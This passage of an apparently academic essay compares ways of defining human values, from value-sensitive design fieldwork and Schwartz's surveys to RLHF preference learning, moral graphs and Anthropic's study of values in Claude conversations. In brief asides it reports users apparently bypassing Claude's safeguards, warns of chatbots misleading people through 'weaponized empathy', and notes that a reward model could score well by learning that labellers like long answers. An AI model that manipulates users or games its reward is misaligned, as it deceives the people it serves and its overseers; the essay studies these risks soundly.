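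The workshop organisers recruited 12 researchers from fields including machine learning, design and the humanities. Two weeks before the workshops, each participant began a "misalignment diary", recording moments when the model's response did not fit the situation, what they did about it, and whether that helped. The participants then met in four groups for about three hours. They discussed what had happened, then why it mattered, and then which values were at stake. The organisers gave them no list of values, to avoid priming them, and encouraged them to keep to the details of the incident rather than use big words like "fairness" or "autonomy".

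The diaries record many ordinary annoyances. One participant asked broadly for publications on antislavery movements and got mostly American material. Another asked for help with a research design, and the model suggested that excluding people in a mental health crisis would be untrue to their lived experience. A third spent longer prompting the model for a figure than it would have taken to draw one.

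Participants identified values from such incidents. Scientific integrity and the reliability of research came up repeatedly. Less common values included replicability, intellectual humility, nuance, and confidence in one's own knowledge. Participants also named broader commitments, such as sustainability, respect, and human care. One group noticed that reliability and sustainability could conflict.

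Most of the research values do not appear on the VSD list, although sustainability does, and the list's welfare and courtesy are fairly close to care and respect. This gives Le Dantec and colleagues some support. A team that asked only about the listed values might have missed replicability, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to use a chatbot with their data. However, a team could have guessed without a diary that researchers care about good research.

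The method starts from things going wrong, so the diaries would have recorded little about values that the model respected. Participants noticed a value when the model violated it, and a few reported satisfactory results with no misalignment. Arzberger and colleagues also acknowledge that participants often struggled to connect an incident with a value. The paper's list of values includes "lack of critical self-reflection", which looks like a complaint that was never reworded as a value.

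The study recruited 12 people through personal academic networks, so it cannot show how common any of these values are. Arzberger and colleagues do follow Borning and Muller's advice about the researchers' voice. They say that most of the team identify as White Europeans, that academic work has shaped their understanding of values, and that this may make them less sensitive to how other people express theirs.

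### How would anyone recognise a value?

A serious objection to discovering values without deciding anything beforehand is that a researcher with no prior notion of what a value is could not say which observations concern values. A week of fieldwork produces hundreds of observations, many of them of people grumbling, joking, making tea or forgetting their passwords.

Scholars disagree about where to look for values in design. JafariNaimi and colleagues describe some who connect values with a product's effects on what people can do, others who point to the intentions of its makers or the preferences of its users, and others who think that values emerge when people argue about what they should value. Researchers who hold these different views will identify different values when they observe the same workshop.

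A team can define what counts as a value without listing values in advance, and can still be surprised by which values it finds. Arzberger and colleagues gave participants no list, but they did define values as the "principles, commitments, and qualities that matter in your work" that participants wanted their interactions with AI to respect and support. They also gave examples of what did not count, such as a personal taste for blue over brown.

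This reply saves the method but gives up the idea that values simply emerge from practice. The definition excluded tastes before anybody had named a value, and its mention of work may have helped put research values at the top of the results. That is fine as long as readers know about it. But fieldwork cannot replace a definition of value, because the team still faces the question of how broad that definition should be when it writes its instructions to participants.

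Pragmatists can add that the starting definition is open to revision. If participants kept insisting that a colour mattered to them, and could explain why, the team might decide that its definition was wrong. This is reasonable and fits the idea of a working definition. But the team needs a reason to change the definition, and insistence alone is a poor one, since people can also insist on discrimination.

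### The six cases again

Fieldwork helps most with the daughter who wants an alarm to reach her within 30 seconds. If the team asks why she chose 30 seconds, she might describe the afternoon her father spent on the bathroom floor. The value is then his safety, or perhaps her peace of mind, and 30 seconds is her guess at what it requires. The team might also learn, by spending a day with her, that she cannot answer her phone at work, in which case the alarm should go to somebody else.

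The morning tea is one of the man's values, and watching him would show what he cares about in it. It may be the tea itself, or half an hour when nobody needs anything from him. The team could test the second possibility by asking the carers to stay away until nine and seeing whether he is content.

His wish that only his doctor should know when he gets up is also a value. It may be new, because before the sensors perhaps nobody else could have known, so he had no reason to think about it. Van de Poel and Kudina's account suggests asking him again after a month.

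His refusal of carers from another ethnic group would show up in both his words and his behaviour, so a team that takes values as it finds them must record the refusal as a value. If he explains it with a story about a bad experience, the team has a reason, from the study of design talk, not to assume that the experience caused it. If the team treats the refusal as a hypothesis, it has grounds to reject it, but only if the test includes the carers.

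A list of values would be most useful for spotting that the camera would film the night carers, because a team with "privacy" on its list could think of this without visiting the house. Nobody has mentioned the filming, so interviews with the man and his daughter would not reveal it, and neither would a diary until the camera was running. A team that spent a night in the house might see a carer change her shirt in the living room and realise what the camera would record.

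Whether the man's wish for a green casing counts as a value depends on the definition the team starts with. Under the one that Arzberger and colleagues used, the wish looks like a preference for blue over brown, and so is not a value. A visit to his home could change that judgment. If every other device there is hospital white, he may want green so that guests don't take him for a patient.

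## Values as measurable motives

Fieldwork can reveal in detail what a few people value, but social psychologists want to compare thousands of people in dozens of countries, so they ask everyone the same questions. To suit this method, most of them now define a value as a kind of motive, a broad goal that a person considers desirable and ranks against other goals.

### From Kluckhohn to Schwartz

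Kluckhohn (1951) defined a value as a conception of the desirable that influences what a person aims at and how they pursue it. The psychologist Milton Rokeach made this idea measurable by survey. In 1973 he defined a value as an "enduring belief" that one way of behaving, or one state of existence, is preferable to its opposite. He listed 36 values and had people rank them by importance. Half were ends, such as freedom or a world at peace, and half were ways of behaving, such as being honest or polite. Cheng and Fleischmann (2010), in *Developing a Meta-Inventory of Human Values*, report that Rokeach chose the values largely by intuition, after reading earlier work on values and personality.

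Shalom Schwartz, who built on Rokeach's survey, defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as "guiding principles" in the life of a person or group. He was more interested in how values relate to each other than in improving Rokeach's list. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) calls the earlier lists "more or less arbitrary".

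In these definitions, a goal only has to be desirable to the person who has it, whether or not it is a good thing to want. A man who thinks it desirable to dominate his neighbours holds dominance as a value. Like VSD's 2006 definition, these definitions describe held values.

Schwartz (2022) lists six features that all values share. A woman who values her independence can illustrate them:

1. Values are beliefs that carry feeling. She gets upset when her son rearranges her kitchen without asking.
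2. They refer to desirable goals that motivate action. She learns to drive at sixty so that she need not ask for lifts.
3. They apply across situations. She wants to make her own decisions at work, at the doctor's and at home.
4. They serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. She dislikes a phone that updates itself, probably without thinking about independence at all, since people tend to notice their values only when two of them conflict.
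5. People rank their values by importance. She also values safety, but less.
6. The relative importance of several values guides action. She declines a fall alarm because independence outweighs safety for her, and somebody who valued independence just as much but safety more might accept it.

The third feature makes this definition narrower than VSD's, because a wish about one object or occasion is at most a sign of a value, however strongly somebody feels it. It also makes the definition more precise, because a team can ask whether the person wants the same thing in other situations. The definition is still not perfectly precise, since Schwartz does not say how many situations a goal has to cover.

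### Ten values in a circle

In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021), Schwartz derives values from three universal requirements: people's biological needs, their need to coordinate with each other, and the survival and welfare of groups. The original theory has ten values, which fall into four broader categories.

| Value | What the person wants | Wider group |
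|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | To think and act independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and society | Conservation |
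| Conformity | Not to upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | To keep up the customs of a culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to one | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, roughly in this order, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible because the same action can serve both. A promotion, for example, may bring both success and authority. Values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Somebody who is always looking for novelty will probably neglect old customs, and somebody set on their own success may have little time to help others. People can hold two opposed values, but they usually have to pursue them at different times.

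Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* describes an experiment in which 90 participants in Israel completed a values survey and then chose how to divide money between themselves and an unidentified partner. The cooperative choice meant giving up a little money so that the partner got as much as possible. Among people who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% cooperated. In each of the other three groups, including people who rated both values high, between 35% and 43% did. The groups were small, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but the gap is large. Apparently, we can't predict much about whether somebody will cooperate from how much they value benevolence unless we also know how much they value power, which conflicts with it.

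The boundaries between the ten values are a matter of convenience. Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which one colour shades into the next, and has called his own division of it "arbitrary" since 1992. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle into 19 values. It splits security, for example, into personal safety and the stability of society, partly because of a study in Italy, Spain and Germany. In that study, people who valued a stable society highly were more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences, but concern for personal safety did not predict this opinion. The paper also separates out humility, which older questionnaires had mixed with tradition, and "face", the wish to protect one's public image. Researchers who want fewer values can merge neighbouring ones to return to ten or four.

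### The questionnaires

Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate 57 abstract items, such as "equality" and "pleasure", as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The questionnaire worked less well with adolescents and people with little schooling, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people and say how similar each person is to them. One portrait, which measures conformity, reads "It is important to her never to annoy anyone". The latest version has 57 portraits, three for each of the 19 values, and six possible answers, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me".

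The portraits never use the word "values". This avoids some of the trouble Cooper's product designers had explaining how their values influenced their work, because people can recognise themselves in a portrait without a theory of what they value. But they can still flatter themselves. Four of the six answer options express some similarity and only two express none, because people tend to think they ought to find values important.

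Few definitions of values have been tested as thoroughly as Schwartz's. He and Cieciuch gave this version of the questionnaire to 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. In the combined data, the 19 values fell around the circle in the order the theory predicts. For 15 of the values, answers to the three portraits were acceptably consistent in at least 41 groups. Answers for humility were that consistent in only four. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that a Chinese version measured the 19 values consistently among 9,590 people.

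Researchers can use the results to compare the order in which two groups rank their values, or to check whether older people value tradition more in both groups. They cannot safely conclude from a higher average score that one country values security more than another, because the 49 groups did not pass the statistical test for comparing averages and most were convenience samples.

### Turning ratings into priorities

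Some people rate nearly everything highly, while others give few high ratings. Researchers usually correct for this by centring the scores. For the version in the European Social Survey, GESIS, a German social science institute, instructs researchers to subtract each person's average across all items from their raw score for each value.

In an invented example, a father and daughter complete a short questionnaire with two portraits for each of four values, rating each portrait from 1 to 6. His average across all eight is 5.0 and hers is 3.5.

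| Value | Father, raw | Father, centred | Daughter, raw | Daughter, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 6.0 | +1.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Benevolence | 5.5 | +0.5 | 4.5 | +1.0 |
| Security | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | +1.5 |
| Power | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 | −2.5 |

Both have a raw score of 5.0 for security, but centring subtracts each person's average score across all values. Security is then her highest priority (5.0 − 3.5 = +1.5) and only average for him (5.0 − 5.0 = 0). If they had to choose together between a safer home and a freer one, the centred scores would be a better guide than the raw scores to how they would disagree.

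Borg and Bardi, who examine whether to use raw or centred ratings, quote Schwartz's reason for centring: trade-offs between values influence what people do, so the relative importance of the values is what counts. The cooperation experiment supports this. But centring assumes that a high average reflects a habit of giving high ratings, and some people may actually care more about all the values. Centred scores cannot distinguish a passionate person from an indifferent one with the same priorities. *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), a manual for the latest questionnaire, therefore specifies which analyses should use centred scores.

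### Values in design and software research

Cheng and Fleischmann wanted a list of values for analysing texts, such as testimony about internet policy, as well as for surveys. They compared 12 existing inventories, including those of Rokeach, Schwartz and VSD. After reviewing seven definitions, they defined values as "guiding principles of what people consider important in life", which adds "guiding principles", a psychologist's phrase, to VSD's 2006 wording. Because of this addition, they excluded items such as "my boss" and "customers", which came from an inventory for business managers and were not guiding principles.

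The 12 inventories contained 48 different concepts, and Cheng and Fleischmann kept the 16 that appeared in at least five inventories. Freedom and helpfulness appeared most often, in nine each. Privacy, trust and calmness, all on the VSD list, were not among the 16. Cheng and Fleischmann merged accountability into responsibility and informed consent into honesty.

This procedure measures how often earlier researchers listed a value, which is a poor guide to its importance in design. Half the inventories concerned work or management, and most dated from before the web. Merging values also loses distinctions designers need. A website could honestly announce that it tracks every visitor without letting anyone refuse, which would satisfy honesty but not informed consent. Cheng and Fleischmann expected researchers to tailor the list, and a design team probably should add privacy back.

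*A Study on the Prevalence of Human Values in Software Engineering Publications* (Perera, Mougouei and colleagues, 2019) used 58 specific values based on Schwartz's theory to find out which values software researchers work on. Seven raters classified 1,350 papers published between 2015 and 2018 in two leading conferences and two leading journals. Two raters read the title, abstract and keywords of each paper.

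In a trial run, the raters found that almost any paper could count as relevant to some value. A paper about software testing helps testers, for example, so it might count under "helpful". The raters therefore decided to count a paper as relevant only if its main contribution was to define, refine, measure, deliver or validate a value in software. By that standard, 216 papers (16%) were relevant and 1,105 were not, and the raters could not agree on the other 29. Thirty-five of the 58 values were not addressed in any paper. The raters agreed on the category of 195 relevant papers, and 80 of these (41%) concerned security.

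Perera and colleagues conclude that software engineering research neglects most human values. The 16% figure supports this conclusion fairly well, although the strict standard keeps it low. The 35 missing values are weaker evidence, because the list includes values such as "mature love", and it is hard to say how much software research should address them. Even after discussing their disagreements, the raters agreed on the specific value for only 115 of the 216 relevant papers, so a standard list evidently does not guarantee that people will apply it the same way.

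Researchers have recently used the questionnaire to check an AI system's guesses about people's values. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people message a chatbot for a month. A language model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer Schwartz's 57 portraits. Its predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers once the researchers combined the portraits for each value, but it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Perhaps people chat more about their decisions than about customs they take for granted. Participants did complain that the AI made too much of whatever they happened to mention.

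Thirteen of the 20 participants left convinced that AI can understand human values. This shows that the system was persuasive, but not that it was accurate. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding to mislead people. They could check accuracy separately against the questionnaire, but researchers whose only data on values are people's preferences between AI responses have no such check.

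### Where does privacy belong?

Yun and colleagues recommend that chatbots that infer users' values should protect users' privacy, but neither privacy nor accountability is among the 19 values their questionnaire measures. This makes the theory awkward to use in design.

Schwartz could reply that the broad values already cover these concerns. When researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed, the new items fitted into the existing ten values. The list of 58 items that Perera and colleagues used includes privacy under self-direction. Yet their raters put 12 papers on privacy under security instead. Perera and colleagues wonder whether software engineers understand values differently from social scientists.

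Both classifications can be right, because people want privacy for different reasons. A woman may draw her curtains so that she can dance as she likes, so that burglars do not see her television, or so that the neighbours do not see the mess. In Schwartz's terms, her motive would be self-direction, personal security or face, respectively. His theory sorts values by why people want things, whereas the VSD list mostly sorts them by what a technology could protect or damage. A designer who knew only the woman's motive would not know that she needs curtains. Accountability fits the theory even less well, since people usually demand it of organisations rather than pursue it as a goal in their own lives.

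Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, recommend Schwartz's theory as a starting point for AI but find its values too abstract to connect directly to behaviour. In their example, a factory pollutes a region but also brings it jobs. Someone who cares about the community could defend the factory for the jobs or oppose it for the pollution. A planner could not predict which position a person would take from a high score for concern for others. Sustainability has the same problem as privacy. Perera and colleagues note that it is not among the 58 values, although "protecting the environment" is and covers much of it.

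### Describing values without judging them

The theory also describes what people prize, not whether they should prize it, so control over other people qualifies as a value just as justice does. In the European Social Survey of 2002–3, more than 35,000 people rated their agreement with a statement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Schwartz reports that people who prioritized tradition and conformity tended to agree less, while those who prioritized universalism and hedonism tended to agree more. These correlations help explain the disagreement but give no reason to take either side.

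A psychologist can fairly reply that the theory was only meant to describe people's motives. To predict how people vote, or whether they will share money with a stranger, a researcher has to measure the desire for power along with the nicer motives, because a theory that left out the bad ones would predict less accurately.

This reply is a good defence of the theory, but it does not justify a design team in treating the scores as instructions. If most residents of a town scored high on power and low on tolerance, it would not follow that a team should build them a tool for bullying newcomers.

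### The six cases as motives

The green casing is the clearest case under the definition. The older man's wish concerns the colour of one object, so it is a preference, not a value. It might express a wider love of beauty, which is on the list of 58, but only if he wants beauty in other places too.

His undisturbed morning tea is not a value either, because it is too specific. The value behind it could be pleasure or self-direction. His wish that only his doctor should know when he gets up is also not a value. It may come from self-direction, personal security or face, and the team could not tell from his scores on all three who should receive the data.

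Here too, the daughter's 30 seconds is a requirement. Her motive is probably benevolence, though family safety counted mainly as security in Schwartz's first questionnaire.

Under Schwartz's definition, the man's refusal of carers from another ethnic group is also not a value, because it is an attitude towards particular people. This is not clearly an improvement on the VSD definitions, since his refusal is excluded for being too specific, not for being unjust. If he wanted to keep apart from other ethnic groups everywhere in life, that would be a broad goal and would count as a value.

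The night carers have goals such as independence and safety whether or not they know about the camera, so the camera can threaten their values before anyone mentions it. But to measure those values, the team would have to think of giving the carers a questionnaire, which would show their general priorities but not whether they mind being filmed.

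## Values as preferences in AI research

Psychologists measure values by asking people about themselves, while AI researchers more often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. Many of these researchers treat a large collection of preferences as a record of what people value, though few would say that a value is simply a preference.

### From choices to scores

The idea that choices reveal what people want comes from economics. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, traces it to Samuelson, who distinguished the preferences people reveal by choosing from those they would have if they were rational and informed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that AI researchers took it up because "human values" is a notoriously imprecise term and developers need a precise target for a machine. Economists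 already had such a target in utility, a single number for each outcome. Utility can represent somebody's preferences if they are consistent in certain ways, and a machine can maximise it.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and a person, often a paid labeller, picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. A later method, direct preference optimisation, learns from the same kind of choices without a reward model.

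The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and only the gap between the scores matters. The formula assumes that people usually pick the better answer but sometimes slip.

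In an invented example, a man asks a chatbot whether his 84-year-old mother should stop driving. Answer A suggests that her doctor assess her, and answer B suggests a family discussion. Anna and Ben both pick A, but Anna expects the doctor to stop the mother driving and thinks safety should override the mother's wishes, while Ben expects the doctor to find her fit to drive and thinks she needs protection from an interfering son.

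Suppose A starts with a score of 2 and B with a score of 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% predicted chance that somebody picks A. Training then changes the scores to make the observed choices more probable. Starting from the same scores, Anna's choice and Ben's choice widen the gap by the same amount. If the gap grows to 2, the predicted chance rises to 88%. Both choices enter the data as "A over B", so the score cannot show that one was made for safety and the other for independence.

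This matters if the doctor calls the mother a borderline case, because Anna would then take away the car keys and Ben would let the mother decide. Developers could discover the disagreement by asking both of them about the keys and recording each person's answer, but only if someone thought to ask.

### What 94 papers meant by values

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, studied what alignment researchers mean by values. They chose four papers with more than 1,000 citations each and searched a database for papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted the 576 results by number of citations, discarded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94.

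Five of the co-authors then annotated the papers, two to each paper, using 13 questions. Each question had two possible answers plus "not applicable". Some questions concerned the nature of values: whether there is one basic value or several, whether values change, whether they belong to individuals or groups, and whether they are preferences or principles. Others concerned method, such as whether a paper said whose values it used and how many people had rated the answers. Smart and colleagues had assumed that papers on value alignment would define values, but they found on first reading that few did, so they later added a question about it.

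The table gives their main findings and two measures of how well the annotators agreed. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means the annotators agreed only as often as guessing would produce, and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

| Finding | Share of papers | Annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defined nor described values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
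| Treated values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| Used utility maximisation | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Named no specific group whose values to follow | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Described values "thinly", without social context | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |
| Treated values as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

The annotators agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether a paper defines values. They agreed on 75% of papers, while two annotators who each answered "no" at random 79% of the time would agree on about 67%. Perhaps they differed over what counts as describing a value. For example, a paper whose stated goal is a helpful, honest and harmless model names three values, and a generous reader might call that a description. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 rows of their table average about 70%. They discussed some of the disagreements and left others unresolved.

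The sample also favours preferences. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, so papers that cite them will naturally include a lot of preference learning. Utility maximisation is built into RLHF, as Smart and colleagues acknowledge, which makes the 87% unsurprising. The figures describe this line of work better than they describe alignment research in general, and they describe it up to 2024. (Smart and colleagues do quote one 2025 paper as part of the sample, which does not fit their stated dates.)

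A separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. Definitions of "value alignment" varied and were often shallow, and some papers gave none. The search ended in November 2023, one person coded the papers, and defining value alignment is not quite the same as defining value. But the review screened for papers that tried to define the term, so it did not just cover researchers with no interest in definitions. It seems safe to conclude that researchers often left values undefined, but not that exactly 79% of papers did.

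If a team leaves values undefined, its definition in practice is whatever its labellers chose. This definition is about as broad as possible, because labellers can choose for any reason, including spite or boredom. It is also fairly precise, because every comparison ends with a recorded answer. Alignment researchers do describe values vaguely, as critics usually complain, but the problem with what they measure is its breadth.

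### Why a preference is not a value

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the dominant approach "preferentist". They say preferentists tend to believe that people act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an aligned AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of everyone it serves. Most alignment methods assume at least two of these beliefs. The beliefs rest on the assumption that preferences represent values adequately, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject.

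Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that "preference" is a thin concept, meaning that it evaluates without describing. "Anna prefers A" means only that she ranks A higher. "Honest", "helpful" and "healthy" are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. They argue that people construct their preferences out of thick concepts like these. A system that learns only the preferences will therefore have trouble predicting what people would endorse in a new situation, as with Anna, Ben and the car keys.

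They also argue that some values have no common scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say that either is better. That does not make them equally good, because if they were, a slightly higher salary in one country would make it the better choice, and it probably wouldn't. Scores cannot represent this, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Some evidence suggests that such gaps are common. Li cites experiments by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half the participants chose in ways that did not fit standard models of rational preference.

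Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose modeling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options separately under each relevant concept, trades off the results where she can, and then decides. Anna would rate both answers for safety and for respect, and a model that kept the two ratings separate would show what she had sacrificed. They also propose that AI systems should aim to meet standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards.

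The argument about thin concepts seems to me decisive against defining values as preferences, but much less damaging to using preferences as evidence.

A developer still learns something from knowing that most people picked A, though not why they picked it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept that reward functions have the advantage of being compact and are useful for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values.

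The argument has since grown into a larger programme. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that observed choices mix values with addiction, social pressure and fads. A man who scrolls through videos until two in the morning has revealed a preference for scrolling, though he may wish he were asleep. Economists have tried to exclude distorted choices like this one, but somebody has to judge which choices are distorted, because preferences alone cannot determine that.

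Edelman and colleagues also criticize the main alternative, writing values down in ordinary language. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a recent example, Anthropic asks its AI model, Claude, to be helpful, honest and thoughtful. Edelman and colleagues point out that if a student wants the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could support either giving them or refusing. This is a good objection to one-line principles. It has less force against a long document that explains how its principles fit together, though someone must still interpret it.

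### The case for preferences

Preferences are cheap to collect because a labeller can compare two short answers quickly, without training in ethics or skill at describing values. Developers have cut the cost further by having language models make the comparisons, but it is then unclear whose preferences they are collecting.

Preferences are also testable. Developers can set aside some of the choices, train the reward model on the rest, and check how often it predicts the choices it has not seen. A team that only lists "dignity" as a value has no such check. However, the test shows only that the scores predict choices, and a model could pass it by learning that labellers like long answers.

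One argument for using preferences is that they are neutral between moral theories. A follower of Kant and a utilitarian can both prefer the same answer without first agreeing on what makes it good, which is attractive if philosophers keep disagreeing. Edelman and colleagues reply that there are infinitely many possible comparisons, and researchers need some theory of value to choose among them. For example, a researcher who wants to find out whether somebody values integrity might ask about telling the truth when it would be unkind, but the researcher must already understand integrity to know that this question is relevant.

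That reply is correct about collecting preferences, but the formula itself still favours no moral theory, and its neutrality between Kant and the utilitarians is worth having. The bigger problem is that the formula is just as neutral between good and bad reasons, such as kindness and spite, which few people want. A labeller who picks an answer because it insults immigrants moves the score as much as one who picks it because it is true.

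Researchers can also ask people for the reasons behind their choices. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, quote VSD's 2006 definition of values and try to learn what one value, respect, means to each person. In their first study, 21 participants watched a simulated farmer move around a grid of four orchards, one of which it owned, and explained in a sentence or so whether it was acting respectfully. The researchers used a language model to infer what each participant was considering, such as whether the farmer stayed in its own orchard, and to suggest other things to consider, such as whether it picked up garbage. Participants' ideas of respect varied widely, and the system predicted their judgements significantly better than simpler systems did. The broad definition mattered little here, though, because the researchers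 had already chosen respect as the value.

### Values as what people attend to

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". They wanted to separate values from slogans, goals and preferences. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because she cherishes intimacy but needs the restaurant to be open only so that they can eat there.

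They then narrow the definition to a set of such criteria that a person often attends to together in one kind of choice. Under this definition, people can hold different values that share a name. For example, one person who values honesty watches for doubts about her own claims, another looks for wording that nobody could misread, and a third notices whether what he is saying feels true to himself.

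Klingefjord and colleagues tried it out with 500 people, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three hypothetical questions to a chatbot: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son would not do his homework, and one about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should pay attention to when answering. If the participant offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", the model asked what good thing lay behind it, or when the participant had lived by it. It wrote up the result as a "values card", which the participant could edit.

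Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person moves from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. The researchers linked the two values if a majority said yes. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. Half the participants finished within 15 minutes.

About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place on the graph. On the abortion question, women who had faced the decision expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. That value rose to the top as more people's judgements came in, although these women had no extra votes.

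However, GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote both the cards and the stories meant to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results. A participant may also approve of a card because it is flattering. Cooper's product designers told interviewers attractive stories about their values, and a model that rewrites an angry slogan as a compassionate sentence makes such stories even easier to tell.

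Participants endorsed cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values apply to new situations. But the cards could also be so agreeable that people endorse them regardless of the question, which would be a bad sign for a definition meant to give specific guidance.

The 2024 study did not train a model. In *Wise AI*, Klingefjord describes a $5,550 grant for the next step, fine-tuning an open-source model. Edelman and colleagues then placed the approach in a family they call "thick models of value". These models restrict what may count as a value without listing the values people should have, much as grammar restricts how sentences are formed but not what people use them to say. One model might exclude merely instrumental aims, such as acquiring wealth. Another might require that a value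 remain useful from many points of view, or that it improve on an earlier value. Edelman and colleagues describe the family as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

These restrictions, with good reason, make the definition narrower than "whatever people choose". Its precision depends on the distinction between instrumental and other criteria, which Klingefjord and colleagues admit is "a bit vague". For example, a woman may want money for its own sake, for the security it brings, or without ever having thought about the difference.

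### Counting values in conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) defined a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence an AI system's response to a subjective question. A consideration is "normative" in this sense if it concerns how to respond, whether or not there is good reason for it. They note that philosophers have no agreed definition of values and say they were not aiming for philosophical rigour.

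A team at Anthropic took 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than just facts. Claude models then read these conversations and gave each value a short label. They found 3,307 different values in Claude's responses. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Rarer ones included "filial piety" and "architectural clarity".

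Such a broad definition helps researchers find out which values are present. Schwartz's theory has no obvious place for "logical coherence", but values of this kind, along with practical ones, make up more than half of those Claude expresses. Because the definition also included bad values, the team found occasional instances of "dominance" and "amorality", which led them to conversations in which users had apparently bypassed Claude's safeguards.

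The four-digit count is less precise than it looks. Human reviewers accepted 98.8% of the labels they checked, so Claude seldom invented a value, but another reader might have produced a different list. For example, another reader might not have separated "clarity" from "clear communication", as the list of users' values does. To protect users' privacy, Huang and colleagues counted only the values that users stated explicitly. Because the two lists follow different rules, comparing them doesn't show that Claude has more values than the people it talks to.

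A broad definition made the values easy to collect, but later researchers had to group or discard many of them before they could make comparisons. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a study of AI models arguing about who is at fault in a dispute, started with the 276 values in a middle level of the taxonomy and narrowed them to principles that guide moral judgement. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its own follow-up, *Claude's values across models and languages*, grouped the values into 339 so that it could compare three models in 20 languages. Anthropic then looked for the main dimensions along which 309,815 conversations from May 2026 differed. The Decoder reports that four dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation that remained after allowing for task, topic and users' values.

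### Choices, attention and labels in the older man's home

The table sorts the six cases under the three definitions. Huang and colleagues' definition applies to AI responses, so the last column uses their rule for users, which counts only what people say.

| Case | Whatever people choose | What people attend to, if not merely instrumental | Any consideration people state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Undisturbed morning tea | Counts | Probably a value, once he says what he cherishes in it | A value |
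| 2. Only his doctor knows when he gets up | Counts | Probably a value | A value |
| 3. No carers of another ethnicity | Counts | Unclear | A value |
| 4. An alarm within 30 seconds | Counts | Not a value | Probably a value, such as "promptness" |
| 5. Filming the night carers | No data until somebody asks them | Their values exist, but nobody has asked | Not a value yet |
| 6. A green casing | Counts | Unclear | Probably a value, such as "aesthetics" |

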